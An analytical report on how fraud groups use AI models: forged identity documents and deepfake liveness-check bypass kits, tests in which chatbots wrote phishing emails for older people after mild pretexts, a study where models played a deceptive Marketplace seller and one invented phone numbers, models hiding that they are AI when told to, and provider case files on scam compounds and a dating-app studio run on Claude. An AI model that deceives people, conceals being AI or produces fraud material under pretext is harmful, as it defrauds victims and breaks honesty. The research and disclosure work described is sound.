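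Newer video models could give AI providers more influence over fraud. Huxiu describes models that generate an entire moving person from a single photograph and respond during the call, so no operator has to appear on camera with a swapped face, but it names no fraud group that uses one. If the best of these models need a data centre, their providers could cut off fraudulent customers, at least until models of similar quality ran on ordinary hardware.

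### Forged papers for victims and for banks

Some forged documents only have to persuade a victim looking at them on a phone. Others have to pass a bank's or an exchange's identity check, which is much harder.

The images that the Poipet group made with ChatGPT seem suited to persuading victims. Some members posed as law enforcement and told people to pay fines for serious crimes, a story that a forged legal notice would support. OpenAI estimates from the scammers' messages that the operation may have dealt with hundreds of targets. ChatGPT produced at least one forged document for the group, but OpenAI doesn't say how often ChatGPT refused to make one or how many targets received one.

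In this case a major provider, OpenAI, controlled the tool and closed the accounts. But a fake stock-purchase confirmation is easy to make without ChatGPT. Other companies offer image models, people can adapt downloadable ones on consumer hardware, and a competent worker with photo-editing software could make a passable version by hand. Losing ChatGPT would mostly have made the group's work slower and less convenient.

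Specialists also sold cheap forged identity papers. OnlyFake, a website that became widely known in early 2024, sold images of passports and driving licences for about US$15 each. Cox, who later tested Haotian AI, used one to pass an identity check at the cryptocurrency exchange OKX.

Many exchanges and banks ask for a picture of a document and then a selfie or short video to establish that a living person matches the photograph, a step called a liveness check. ProKYC is a product for defeating both checks. The security company Cato Networks publicised it in October 2024. That month, Axios' *Dark web AI defeats human verification on crypto exchanges* (2024) described it as a tool for money launderers, who need a steady supply of accounts. A year's subscription cost US$629, according to Mindplex. In a demonstration, a false Australian passport and a matching deepfake video passed the checks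 of Bybit, one of the largest exchanges.

Huber, the TD Bank investigator, has since compared an old version of the product with newer ones in a Black Hat talk, which Seals (2026) reported in *AI Sends Global Crime Syndicates into Fraud Nirvana* for the trade publication Dark Reading. The old version turned a photograph and stolen personal details into a passport and a video of a person moving their head. Newer versions have separate workflows for particular exchanges and financial companies. They can produce a "selfie with ID", in which the imaginary customer holds up the forged document, or a picture of the document lying on a desk. They also make the image file's location data match the claimed country.

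The vendor had reason to add all this, because Seals notes that the basic deepfakes worked less well once verification companies had improved their detection. The defences therefore raised costs first for the kit's developers, who spread them over all their customers. A fraud group that subscribes gets the improvements without doing the research itself.

The other things a forger needs are cheap. *$300 AI tool kits let criminals bypass bank security* (American Banker, 2026), which covers an earlier talk by Huber, lists a Social Security number for as little as US$20, a full background report for US$100 and a suitable printer for about US$136. With an AI face generator, the total is less than US$300. That can't include a year of ProKYC at its 2024 price, and it covers a more basic forgery, with a real person's name and an invented face.

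Huber showed one exchange's liveness check failing within five minutes. Such demonstrations prove the attack can work, but speakers naturally choose examples that succeed, and neither talk, as reported, gave a success rate. Huber also told his audience not to panic about the latest video generators, such as China's Kling, because criminals were already defeating the checks with older technology. If he is right, stricter rules for the latest generators would have done little to stop these kits.

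ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Netizens Face Escalating Cyber Threats as Fraudsters Deploy AI Face-Swapping* (2026) reports that police in Jiaozhou, in China's Shandong province, broke up a group that had bought people's names, identity numbers and photographs for less than US$2 a profile. The group used AI to make the still faces blink and move, and passed the identity checks of major Chinese social media and video apps. It allegedly registered and sold more than 80,000 accounts. At one profile per account, the stolen data would have cost less than US$160,000.

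An image provider could have refused to make the Poipet group's forged passports. ProKYC's developers could refuse to serve launderers, but that would mean giving up their business. Nobody can withdraw the stolen data or open image tools already in circulation. The exchange, bank or platform that receives a forged identity usually has the best remaining chance to stop it. AI providers are in the same position when they ask a customer for a photo ID and a selfie, although Huber and Cato Networks showed checks failing at cryptocurrency exchanges, not at AI providers.

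## Can models and filters recognise fraud?

Hosted models usually refuse requests that openly mention fraud, and some filters catch scams built on threats or demands for money. Romance baiting gets past both because most of its messages are friendly and, on their own, harmless. None of the three filters that Gressel and colleagues tested correctly identified a single romance-baiting dialogue. Even with a much better filter, most of the people flagged would be honest, because fraud is probably rare among the millions of conversations on a popular service. This pushes providers towards judging whole accounts, which reduces users' privacy and leads to wrongful bans.

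### Facts outside the message

A scam compound worker who asks a model to translate "I kept thinking about you today" into Portuguese makes the same request as someone writing to a boyfriend in Lisbon. The worker's message is fraudulent because the woman whose photographs the worker uses didn't write it and a colleague will later ask for money, but the sentence contains neither fact. *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) makes the same point about phishing, which means tricking people into clicking a link or giving up private information. A bank's real fraud warning and a fake one may differ only in where the link leads.

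In Reuters' *We set out to craft a phishing scam* (2025), Dave Willner, who led OpenAI's trust and safety team in 2022 and 2023, calls chatbots' defences against fraud "deeply imperfect", partly because companies risk losing customers if their chatbots refuse too many requests. For example, a chatbot that refused to translate affectionate messages would stop some scammers but also drive away many couples.

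### Phishing emails to older people

To test chatbots' refusals, Reuters reporters asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek for emails that would defraud older people. The chatbots mostly refused when the request made that purpose clear, but all six wrote such emails after mild persuasion or an innocent-sounding pretext. They were also inconsistent. Grok refused to write an email asking older people for their life savings, then wrote one a few minutes later in a new session. Google said it had retrained Gemini after Reuters showed the company what the chatbot had written.

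Heiding, a Harvard researcher who worked with Reuters, ran a more systematic test with Lermen. They sent 40 requests to each of six models, some blunt and others with a pretext. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 helped least. The other four each complied with at least 70% of the requests in one or more of the test's four categories.

Reuters and Heiding then tested nine of the chatbots' emails on 108 volunteers from two organisations for older people in California. The reporters had picked the nine most promising from several dozen, as a criminal might. Twelve volunteers (11%) clicked on a link, a success rate of 4.5% across the 268 emails sent. The security company Proofpoint found that 5.8% of the test phishing emails its clients sent to their own employees succeeded. The two groups are too different to compare closely, but the result gives no reason to think that the AI-written emails were unusually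 persuasive.

The study didn't compare the chatbots' emails with human-written ones, and people who click on a link won't necessarily go on to pay. The volunteers also knew they had joined a study about emails, which may have made them more careful than usual. Most of the clicks came from Meta AI's emails, but Reuters warns that the study wasn't designed to rank the chatbots.

### Help with a whole fraud

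In *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026), Mai, Gausen and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute tested 14 models with sequences of 12 requests that followed a fraud from planning to expansion. The requests were about romance scams, the impersonation of chief executives and identity theft. Police and policy experts checked the scenarios and helped to write the grading scale. Of the 20,088 graded responses, 88.5% were refusals or offered only generic information, and 5.6% contained material that a criminal could use immediately, or something more advanced.

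The models gave more help when each request sounded legitimate. On a six-point scale where 1 is a refusal, the average score for identity theft rose from 1.17 to 1.89. The change was smaller for romance and executive fraud, where the line between legitimate and harmful requests is less clear. One model refused a request because the sequence of requests suggested malicious intent, but in another run it answered the same request with technical details and a caution. So a model can infer intent from earlier messages, but not reliably.

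The 88.5% figure is more reassuring about beginners than about organised groups. Mai and colleagues measured whether models supplied useful knowledge and materials for fraud, but a scam compound already has playbooks and experienced managers. Its workers mostly want translations and replies, which they can request without mentioning a crime.

Newer models have replaced those in both studies, and their developers report some progress. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 tended to raise concerns about the purpose of a request earlier in a conversation than its predecessor did. In July the company said that Claude Opus 5 responded safely to a high proportion of openly harmful single requests and rarely refused harmless ones. Over longer conversations, it behaved much like the previous model.

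### Ten current models as the seller

An independent test from November 2026 is less encouraging. In *I Do Intend to Deliver*, Squire (2026) had ten models play a Facebook Marketplace seller who offers free patio furniture but wants all or half of a US$70 delivery fee in advance. In the real version of this scam, the furniture never arrives. The models included Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol Pro, Grok 4.7 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3. Each also played the buyers, who ranged from credulous to guarded.

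The buyer paid in advance in 737 of the 1,200 conversations (61%). Grok refused to play the seller in all 120 of its conversations. It had behaved very differently a year earlier, when Reuters tested it on a different task. Meta's Muse broke off to warn the buyer in 55 of its conversations. The other eight models played the seller almost every time.

Ranking models by refusals alone would be misleading. Opus 5.5 refused only three times, but its buyers paid in advance in just 25 of 120 conversations because it usually agreed to take the money on delivery. Alibaba's Qwen never refused, and its buyers did so in 89. Squire therefore recommends scoring models by what happens to the other party's money.

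In 472 conversations the seller recognised a possible scam in its reasoning or messages, and in 133 of those the buyer still paid. In one of them, Claude Sonnet 5.5 reasoned that the arrangement was legitimate because it intended to deliver. Squire treats this as a failure to consider the buyer's risk. But the seller's instructions never mentioned a scam, and the decisive fact, that the furniture didn't exist, was again missing from the conversation. The instructions contained warning signs, such as discouraging collection, though an honest but pushy seller could have given much the same instructions.

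The invented identities are harder to excuse. The guarded buyer wanted proof of a real, traceable person. Kimi made up a phone number in 16 conversations with this buyer, who paid each time.

The 61% doesn't estimate how many people would fall for the scam, because Squire designed the buyers to be persuadable and their instructions mentioned a simulation. One model played both sides, so a low payment rate could also mean that the buyer was suspicious, not that the seller was reluctant to deceive. The test is better evidence of the models' willingness to take part and of the cost of running both sides, which was about 2.5 US cents per payment.

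### Three filters and a thousand dialogues

Filters might catch what the models let through. Gressel and colleagues tested three filters offered to software developers: Meta's Llama Guard 3, OpenAI's Moderation API and Google's Perspective API. The researchers considered it unethical to send real victims' chats to these services, so they had GPT-4.1 write four types of dialogue, 250 of each. The romance-baiting dialogues ran for seven days, with 30 to 50 turns a day, and covered only the Hook and the Line. Human experts reviewed 40% of them for realism. The researchers counted a dialogue as flagged if the filter flagged any message in it.

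| Type of dialogue | Llama Guard 3 | OpenAI Moderation | Google Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax scam | 97.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| E-commerce scam | 75.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Romance baiting | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
| Ordinary chat | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

Llama Guard did well on tax scams, which are short and full of threats. It has a category for non-violent crime, whereas the OpenAI and Google tools mainly detect toxic language, so it is unsurprising that they scored zero on tax and e-commerce scams.

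OpenAI's filter flagged 18.8% of the romance-baiting conversations, but the researchers read the flagged ones and found that every flag was a mistake. In one, the filter had classed an affectionate joke about somebody's awkwardness as harassment. Their length may explain much of the figure. Each had about 280 turns, so a filter that wrongly flagged one message in 1,350 at random would flag nearly a fifth of the conversations.

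The test doesn't cover the private systems that OpenAI or Anthropic run on their own services, which can use account data as well as text. It also gave the filters the full chat between scammer and victim. A provider may see much less if a scammer uses its model only for translation.

Models also have difficulty with real cases. *PreScam* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2026) extracted 11,573 scam conversations from 177,989 reports that the public had sent to the Better Business Bureau, an American consumer organisation. It then tested whether models could tell when a scammer was about to move to the final stage, such as a demand for payment. Classifiers trained on these conversations clearly beat general-purpose language models without that training, but Sun and colleagues conclude that current models still struggle to follow how the risk builds from one turn to the next.

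### "Are you a bot?"

Another safeguard would be for the model to admit to being an AI when a victim asks. This can help only if the model itself is talking to the victim, as in the dating-app studio. A compound worker who pastes text from ChatGPT can answer the question himself.

Gressel and colleagues instructed GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 to pose as a human, then asked each model five versions of the question, 20 times each. None of the 300 answers disclosed that it came from AI. Newer models have since replaced all three, but two studies from the UK AI Security Institute found a similar weakness in 2026. *Disclosure By Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, March 2026) reported that models often disclosed that they were AI by default, less often when playing a role, and hardly ever when told to hide it.

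The larger study, *RealityTest* (2026), used questions that people in 49 countries had written or spoken. When asked directly, 17 text models disclosed that they were AI between 8% and 92% of the time, and did so less often in scam scenarios than in customer service. A single instruction to conceal that they were AI cut the rate to between 3% and 27%, even among the best performers. Claude Opus 4.6's rate fell below 5%, from almost 90% when it had no role to play.

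Many victims would never ask whether they are talking to an AI. Only 31% of the responses that *RealityTest* collected included the direct question, and people were less direct in dating scenarios, probably because the question could offend a real match. Gausen and colleagues still want developers to build disclosure into the model, since an app's operator can remove a label from the screen. They would require disclosure only when a user asks directly, so that companion and role-play apps could keep using invented characters.

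### A week on WhatsApp

Gressel and colleagues tested how much trust an undetected chatbot can win. They had 22 people chat with two partners on WhatsApp for seven days, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. The participants thought both partners were human, but one was software built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The software delayed its replies, added small typing errors and kept summaries of earlier days. Both partners followed an agenda based on scammers' playbooks, but with the romance left out.

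On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. The AI partner persuaded 46% of participants (about ten people), while the human partner persuaded 18% (about four). Participants also trusted the AI more on the study's combined scale (p = 0.007) and sent it most of their messages. One participant asked the AI partner whether it was using AI, and believed its explanation that it was typing between work projects.

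The trial doesn't show that AI outperforms professional scammers, because the human partners were university recruits with six hours of training. Most participants came from one university's community and its networks, and ten of the 32 who enrolled dropped out. The human and AI partners recommended different apps, which could account for part of the gap. Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than sending savings to a trading platform, and the participants had agreed to keep talking, unlike a stranger who gets a "wrong number" text.

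Even so, two ordinary hosted models kept up trust-building for a week, which is most of what junior workers do in the Line. Both models are now out of date, but Squire's test suggests that many of their successors would also play a deceptive role. Because the buyers in that test were models, its results can't be used to update the 46% figure.

### One fraud in 100,000 conversations

A provider could train a filter specifically for fraud, but its usefulness would depend heavily on how common fraud is. Suppose, for illustration, that a service handles 100 million conversations, of which 1,000 (1 in 100,000) are fraudulent. The filter detects 90% of the fraudulent conversations and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the honest ones.

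- Correct flags: 90% of 1,000 = 900
- False alarms: 0.1% of 99,999,000 ≈ 100,000
- Share of flags that are correct: 900 ÷ 100,900 ≈ 0.9%

More than 99% of flagged conversations would be innocent. Catching every fraud would barely change this, because it would add only 100 correct flags. Cutting false alarms by 90% would help more, but about 92% of the flags would still be wrong.

The assumed false-alarm rate of 0.1% is hard to meet. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.1 refused 0.08% of harmless test prompts, but those were single requests, and a fraud filter reading long conversations has many more chances to make a mistake. Sun and colleagues compared their warning systems at a false-alarm rate of 10%. That rate isn't directly comparable, because a false alarm in their test mostly meant a warning too early in a real scam. But a filter that flagged 10%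 of honest conversations would produce ten million false alarms in this example.

The same filter's flags are much more reliable where fraud is more common. If 1 conversation in 1,000 were fraudulent, nearly half of its flags would be correct. This is why an outside tip, such as the one from WhatsApp about the Poipet group, is so valuable. It lets investigators start with a small set of accounts that are already suspicious.

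### Judging the account

Counting flags by account can also help. Suppose that the 100 million conversations come from 5 million accounts with 20 conversations each, that 50 of these accounts are used only for fraud, and that staff review an account only after three flags. If false alarms fell at random, an honest account would have roughly a one-in-a-million chance of getting three. Staff would review about six honest accounts and practically all 50 fraudulent ones, so about 90% of the accounts they reviewed would be fraudulent.

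But false alarms aren't spread randomly across accounts. A romance novelist or someone in a long-distance relationship may set off the filter repeatedly. If all 100,000 false alarms came from the same 5,000 honest accounts, only about 1% of the reviews would be justified. A provider therefore needs other kinds of evidence, such as the debt ledger in the Poipet case, as well as more flags. Each of the dating-app studio's prompts looked like ordinary role-play, but the studio ran thousands of characters at once, which few people who enjoy role-play do.

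Gressel and colleagues recommend monitoring whole conversations for patterns such as rapid intimacy followed by talk of money. This should work better than checking each message separately, as long as the provider can see the talk of money. When a senior scammer takes over without using the model, the provider sees only the intimacy and has to rely on how the account behaves.

### Privacy and wrongful bans

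To judge accounts by their history, a provider has to keep and analyse customers' histories, including those of people who have done nothing wrong. In the example, staff who reviewed every flagged conversation would read about 100,000 innocent ones. Reviewing accounts might affect far fewer people, but staff could read months of someone's questions about their health, work or marriage. The authorities can also obtain stored conversations. Anthropic says the legal requests it processes may cover content.

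Wrongful bans are hard to count. Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) reports 1,500 reversed bans from 36,000 appeals in the second half of 2024, or about 4%. In the first half of 2026, reversals were about 11% of appeals. The number of banned accounts also grew, from 1.45 million in the second half of 2025 to nearly eight times as many in the next six months.

These figures don't measure the error rate of fraud detection, because Anthropic also bans accounts for other reasons, such as sign-ups from unsupported locations, according to its *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals*. Some people who are banned unfairly won't appeal, so there may be more mistakes than reversals. Users of Anthropic's consumer plans can export their data after a ban for breaking its usage policy. But honest customers may still be without a tool they need for work while they wait for a decision on their appeal, whereas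 a fraud group with spare accounts can carry on.

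## What have providers found and banned?

OpenAI and Anthropic have caught fraud groups using their models to translate, flirt, forge credentials, keep staff records and, in one case, run thousands of fake daters at once. They usually banned the accounts and passed leads to other companies or the authorities. Their published cases are strong evidence of what the groups asked the models to do but weaker evidence of how many people lost money, and they contain very little about what the groups did next. Neither company can see fraud on Google's Gemini, which came second to ChatGPT in the scam software that Di Girolamo examined.

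### Interpreters for task and investment scams

A task scam offers people easy online work at implausible pay, then makes them deposit money to unlock earnings that don't exist. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) describes one that probably ran from Cambodia. Its Chinese-speaking operators used ChatGPT mainly to translate recruits' messages into Chinese and their own replies into English, Spanish, Swahili, Kinyarwanda, German or Haitian Creole. They offered more than US$5 for liking a single TikTok post, while some sellers charge less than US$10 for a thousand likes.

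The group texted what looked like random British mobile numbers, one of which belonged to an OpenAI investigator. People who replied were moved to WhatsApp and then to a "mentor" on Telegram, who soon asked for a deposit of up to several hundred dollars. The introductory messages on these apps apparently didn't come from ChatGPT. They were routine texts that would suit any recruit, so the group had little reason to generate new ones. OpenAI banned the accounts. It couldn't measure the scam's reach, but at least a few recruits had paid, because some were demanding refunds.

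In October 2025, OpenAI reported bans on networks that probably worked from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria. Several posed as investment firms. One Cambodian group sent Americans text messages inviting them to WhatsApp groups where half a dozen members were already discussing their trades, one posing as an expert and the others as investors of varying confidence. The scammers had scripted the discussion in Chinese and translated it in one block. After WhatsApp banned the groups, the scammers generated messages blaming a competitor for false reports.

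The Myanmar centre also used ChatGPT to draw up schedules, assign desks and dormitory places, and manage its accounts. Some of its workers asked what punishment online scammers face. A Nigerian group wanted advice on advertising to wealthy people in Latin America. OpenAI does not say how many victims any of these networks had.

### A dating agency and six law firms

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a more automated business, again very likely in Cambodia, that ran a fake dating agency for Indonesian men. It used a cluster of ChatGPT accounts and one customer's API access. Paid advertisements aimed at people interested in golf, yachts and fine dining led to a chatbot that played a flirtatious receptionist. The chatbot had each man choose from a menu of women and relationships, then sent him to Telegram, where he received both automated replies and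 messages from human workers. A "mentor" then pressed him to pay for a series of "missions", such as buying a VIP card or backing a woman in a competition.

ChatGPT helped the scammers produce daily reports that listed each target, the staff assigned to him and the amount they hoped to take in the "kill", their name for the last and largest payment. It also translated between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers. One or more users asked for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer". OpenAI could therefore see the demand for money as well as the courtship. In compounds where senior staff handle that demand (the "Sinker") without a model, a provider cannot see it.

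A second Cambodian operation in the same report targeted people who had already lost money to fraud. It invented at least six law firms that promised to recover the losses. The "lawyers" claimed to work under the supervision of the International Criminal Court and to charge nothing until the client had the money back, then asked for a 15% service fee or a deposit in advance. The operation used ChatGPT most often to translate, sometimes asking for American English or a lawyer's style. It also used ChatGPT to fake a New York State Bar Association membership card and attorney registration records.

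OpenAI banned the accounts in both cases. The law-firm scam has better outside confirmation than most, because the FBI and at least one firm that the scammers impersonated had publicly warned about it.

The Poipet group, which OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, combined several of these trades and also offered fake gambling bonuses. In their chats, members mentioned individual victims who had lost thousands of dollars, but OpenAI couldn't verify those losses.

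### Services for other criminals

Some offenders use a hosted model to build products for other fraudsters. Anthropic (2025) described four such cases in August. The largest was a Telegram bot with more than 10,000 monthly users, which its Chinese-speaking operators marketed for romance scams. It offered several companies' models and recommended Claude as the one with high emotional intelligence. Customers could generate replies for different stages of a romance and, with other models, improve their profile pictures. The bot supported several languages and targeted people in the United States, Japan and Korea.

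The other three cases involved stolen data and payment cards. A member of a Russian-speaking forum used Claude to turn files taken by password-stealing malware into profiles of the victims' habits and interests. A Spanish-speaking operator used Claude to maintain an invitation-only shop that checked and resold stolen cards. The fourth operator had launched a service selling synthetic identities, but Anthropic's entry on this case repeats the description of the card shop almost word for word, apparently by mistake, so it contains little detail about how the service worked.

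These cases complicate the idea of banning a fraud group. The bot's 10,000 users did not need Anthropic accounts, and some may have worked for groups that Anthropic did not know about. Cutting off the supplier's access could hurt all of them at once, although the bot already offered other models.

### GTG-15001, the dating-app studio

GTG-15001 is Anthropic's internal label for the Chinese studio that built more than 20 dating apps and staffed them with Claude. It is the most detailed fraud case that either company has published, and the only one with a reliable count of the model's output. Over two weeks in April 2026, Claude's personas accounted for about 2.36 million messages. Dividing that total by the other published figures shows the pace of the business:

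- Per user: 2,360,000 ÷ 25,000 ≈ 94 messages, or about 7 a day
- Per persona: 2,360,000 ÷ 4,700 ≈ 500 messages, or about 36 a day
- Altogether: 2,360,000 ÷ 14 ≈ 169,000 messages a day, or 117 a minute

The averages per user and per persona are upper limits, because Anthropic gives the numbers of users and personas as minimums. Individual use also varies widely, since many users of any dating app leave after a few messages while others write all day. Still, the studio kept up many light conversations rather than a few intense ones, since 7 messages a day is far fewer than the 30 to 50 turns a day in the romance-baiting dialogues that Gressel and colleagues simulated.

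This suited how the studio made money. In romance baiting, conversation is a cost that the group hopes to recover with one large theft. The studio sold conversation through its in-app coins, so it would lose income as soon as its personas stopped replying.

Claude ran the personas on its own. The studio told it never to admit to being automated, to deflect requests for photographs or video calls, and to lead each user through a fixed series of stages. Other software faked likes and profile visits, played recorded video when no worker was available, and tracked users who had begun to suspect they were talking to a bot.

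The real people on the apps were gig workers, whom the studio recruited by invitation and paid for each message, video call and social media follow. A small model from another company suggested three replies, and the worker tapped one. Claude could apparently answer if the worker didn't, so even a match with a real person may have involved some automated chat. The small model also scored faces for attractiveness and screened photographs and voices, while a third model edited the profile pictures.

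Refusal did almost nothing to stop the fraud. In effectively all the exchanges Anthropic sampled, Claude stayed in character because the conversations showed neither the payments nor the deception. In a few, users disclosed a serious illness or acute distress, and Claude recognised the potential harm in its reasoning but kept playing the user's date.

Anthropic instead acted against the whole operation, banning the employees' own accounts and many throwaway accounts, most of which the studio had obtained through Chinese resellers. Anthropic doesn't say how it discovered the studio, how long the apps had been running before April, or whether they survived the bans.

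凤凰网's *Anthropic披露AI相亲骗局* (2026), a Chinese news report from the day Anthropic published the case, cautions that all of this came from Anthropic alone, which named neither the studio nor the amount that users lost. Nearly four weeks later, CNA's *‘They did actually feel real’* (2026) still credited the discovery to Anthropic and gave the same proportion of AI profiles, three in four. Anthropic also published ten of the apps' brand names and some of their web domains, so outsiders can at least check that the apps existed.

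### Where the leads came from

When the companies say what prompted a fraud investigation, the lead usually came from outside the model. WhatsApp alerted OpenAI to the Poipet group, and an independent researcher led Anthropic to the Telegram bot. OpenAI's own investigators received scam texts in the cases from June and October 2025, although OpenAI doesn't explicitly say that the texts started the inquiries. It doesn't explain how it found the Indonesian dating agency or the fake law firms.

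In these reports, no provider credits an automated filter with the first alert. Providers may be withholding their detection methods to avoid helping the next group evade them. But because fraud is rare, we would also expect few first alerts to come from filters.

Relying on tips also affects which groups appear in the reports. A scammer who texts thousands of random numbers will eventually reach someone who works for an AI company. A group that spends three months on a few rich widowers probably won't, and its translation requests would look like anyone else's.

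### What 11.4 million bans count

Bans far outnumber the handful of case files. Anthropic closed 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025). It reported 690,000 closures in the next six months and 1.45 million in the second half of 2025. In the first half of 2026 it closed 11.4 million accounts, or about 63,000 a day.

These figures are counts of banned accounts, so they can't be read as counts of criminals or even of people. In September 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese AI company Moonshot of reaching Claude through a network of 5,380 fraudulent accounts. Banning that network would add thousands to the total but might cut off only one company. The same report describes a single account belonging to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who would all be cut off by a ban that added one to the total.

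A ban can also come before any misuse. In October 2024 North Korean hackers opened four accounts with Anthropic, whose automated checks closed two of them before the hackers had typed a prompt. The hackers then abandoned the other two. The checks worked well, but in a total of bans these two closures count the same as closing two accounts that had helped scammers for a year.

Anthropic publishes no separate figure for fraud. The eightfold rise in bans in early 2026 could reflect more users, more mass-produced accounts, better detection or a combination of these. Only about 3.5% of bans in that period were appealed, which suggests that many of the accounts were disposable but doesn't show how many belonged to scammers.

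### Faster fraud or new fraud?

In October 2025, OpenAI said that every scam operation it had banned that year had used AI mainly to gain scale and efficiency. Its full report from that month, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), extends the point to more than 40 networks of all kinds since February 2024, including hackers and propagandists. These networks were adding AI to their existing work rather than designing new work around it.

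The claim of "no new capability" is right about the scams themselves. Criminals posed as lovers, employers and lawyers long before chatbots, and the case files show no new type of deception. But the phrase can also mean that a group could have done the same things without the model, and the case files support that less well.

Language is one test of whether ChatGPT gave scammers a new ability. Task scams are old, but a Chinese-speaking team that can suddenly write in Kinyarwanda can reach victims it otherwise couldn't. Whether ChatGPT made the difference depends on what other tools the team could have used. Ordinary translation software would probably have handled a job advertisement, but it would have been worse at making a message sound like it came from an American attorney.

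The dating-app studio is a harder case for OpenAI's view. If a worker can send one message a minute through a 12-hour shift, or 720 a day, the studio would have needed about 234 people typing every day to match Claude's output. That is close to the 260 or so Hook and Line workers in the Myanmar division that Gressel and colleagues mapped. If Anthropic's total includes the users' own messages, the number of workers falls by roughly half. Either way, the studio didn't have to hire, house and supervise such a workforce, which is most of the business of a scam compound. Anthropic found no novel technique in the case, only a much larger scale, but for a small company that could never have run a compound, that scale is in practice a new capability.

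In its August 2025 report, Anthropic made a stronger claim than OpenAI, arguing that the Telegram bot showed how AI could "dramatically lower barriers" to sophisticated manipulation by helping non-native speakers write persuasive messages. The bot's popularity shows demand, but Anthropic didn't compare the results of scammers who used it with those of scammers who didn't, so the size of the effect is unknown.

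OpenAI's best evidence for the opposite view comes partly from propaganda. In its February 2026 report, some AI-written social media posts drew tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch drew almost none, apparently because some of the accounts that posted them were more popular. OpenAI also thought that targeted advertisements did much to attract victims to the Indonesian dating agency. This evidence shows that distribution matters, but the comparison of posts can't show that AI doesn't matter, because AI wrote all of them.

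Anthropic defines "uplift" as how much more harm an actor causes with AI than without it, and considers speed, scale and depth, but it gives no figure for the dating apps. Even a good estimate of uplift would not show how much a ban hinders a group that can switch to the best available substitute.

### How far to trust the companies

The companies' evidence is best on what happened inside their own services. OpenAI can read the daily reports of expected "kills", and Anthropic can count messages. The companies have no obvious reason to invent such details, some of which embarrass them. Anthropic didn't have to disclose that Claude had kept up the pretence with people who were seriously ill, and OpenAI published pictures of the forged bar card that its model had made.

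Claims about who runs the scams and where they are based are less certain, which is why OpenAI attaches words such as "likely" to nearly every location. The figures on victims are the least reliable because they come mainly from the scammers' own messages. Scammers may exaggerate in these messages, for example when a worker has to meet a supervisor's quota or a supervisor is reporting to an investor.

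OpenAI warns readers about this but doesn't always follow its own warning in its summaries. It introduces the Indonesian dating agency as "likely defrauding hundreds of victims a month". In its discussion of impact, it is more careful, putting the scammers in possible contact with hundreds of targets at once and their takings at perhaps thousands of dollars a day, though it couldn't confirm either claim. Many targets never pay and so never become victims.

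In the same case, OpenAI reproduces a letter demanding 20.5 million rupiah from a victim and wrongly converts the sum to US$12,000. At about 17,000 rupiah to the dollar, it is closer to US$1,200. Anyone who used OpenAI's dollar figure to estimate losses would overstate them about tenfold, though the mistake doesn't cast doubt on the letter.

Selection is a bigger problem than accuracy in providers' reports. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel cases, not typical ones. The dating-app studio therefore shows what a fraud business can do with a hosted model, but the 20 apps can't be used to estimate how many such studios exist. OpenAI has published more cases of routine use, but readers can't tell how many others it found and left out.

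Each company also sees only part of a group's work. OpenAI could watch the Cambodian task scammers translate their messages, but it learned only from complaints elsewhere that people had paid.

The reports give the least detail about what happened after a ban. OpenAI says scam centres very often try to restart, and Anthropic reports that an operator it banned in a biology case returned within days. Neither company has followed a banned fraud group for, say, six months to see whether it returned, moved to another model or closed, so a ban shows only that the group lost some accounts.

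Both companies have an interest in how readers interpret the cases. A long list of bans makes a provider look vigilant, and a finding that AI adds little makes its product look less dangerous. The reports also support the companies' political aims. OpenAI's October 2025 report begins with the company's case for "democratic AI" and a reference to its advice to the US government. Anthropic published the dating-app case alongside accusations that seven Chinese laboratories had copied Claude's abilities. These interests don't make the evidence false, but they are a reason to give the logs and counts more weight than the companies' interpretation of them. OpenAI's estimate that people use ChatGPT more often to identify scams than to commit them calls for the same caution because nobody outside the company can check it.

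### What other people can do with the findings

Disclosure can be useful even when the numbers are poor. Anthropic gave Apple and Google details that could link apps the studio had designed to look unrelated, and published the brand names. A man who has spent money on one of the apps can now find out that his matches were probably software. OpenAI and Meta exchanged information about scammers in 2025, and each used it for further investigations and bans.

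One company's public report can also help another recognise a group it has already banned. After reading an Anthropic report on a propaganda campaign, OpenAI realised that it had banned the same people a year earlier. The two companies' fraud reports contain no such match so far, but fraud groups tend to use several models at once, which suggests that matches exist.

The most unusual evidence is about the workers. Police and charities often learn about conditions in a compound only after someone escapes. Members of the Poipet group used ChatGPT to translate discussions of visa overstays and recruitment bonuses, and to record loan repayments. Some conversations were about apparent detention and attempts to escape, and others were about whether people forced by traffickers to run scams could be prosecuted. OpenAI couldn't establish any individual's circumstances, but such records could support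 a trafficking investigation as well as a fraud case. They also suggest that the person behind a banned account may be a captive, which matters when a company passes names to the police.

OpenAI also published some of the images the group made to advertise "chatter" jobs in Poipet. Charities can use them to warn people before they travel, without identifying anyone.

Formal requests from governments remain rare compared with bans. In the second half of 2025, Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts. It received two government requests for the content of conversations, covering eight accounts, and 20 for other data, covering 55. It handed over data in nine of these 22 cases. The comparison is rough, because the requests concern crimes of every kind and exclude any leads that Anthropic volunteered. But it suggests that governments requested data on very few of the banned accounts, so if the bans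 exposed many fraudsters to the police, it was mainly through information that Anthropic chose to share.

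## Can a banned group return, and do identity checks stop it?

A banned group can usually return if it is willing to pay. Resellers offer access to leading models at a fraction of the official price, and their suppliers can reportedly replace closed accounts within hours. The documented returns involve researchers and rival AI companies, not fraud groups, but fraud groups can buy from the same market. Identity checks make accounts more expensive and mass sign-ups harder, but they do much less to stop a buyer who uses an account somebody else has verified.

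### A market in other people's accounts

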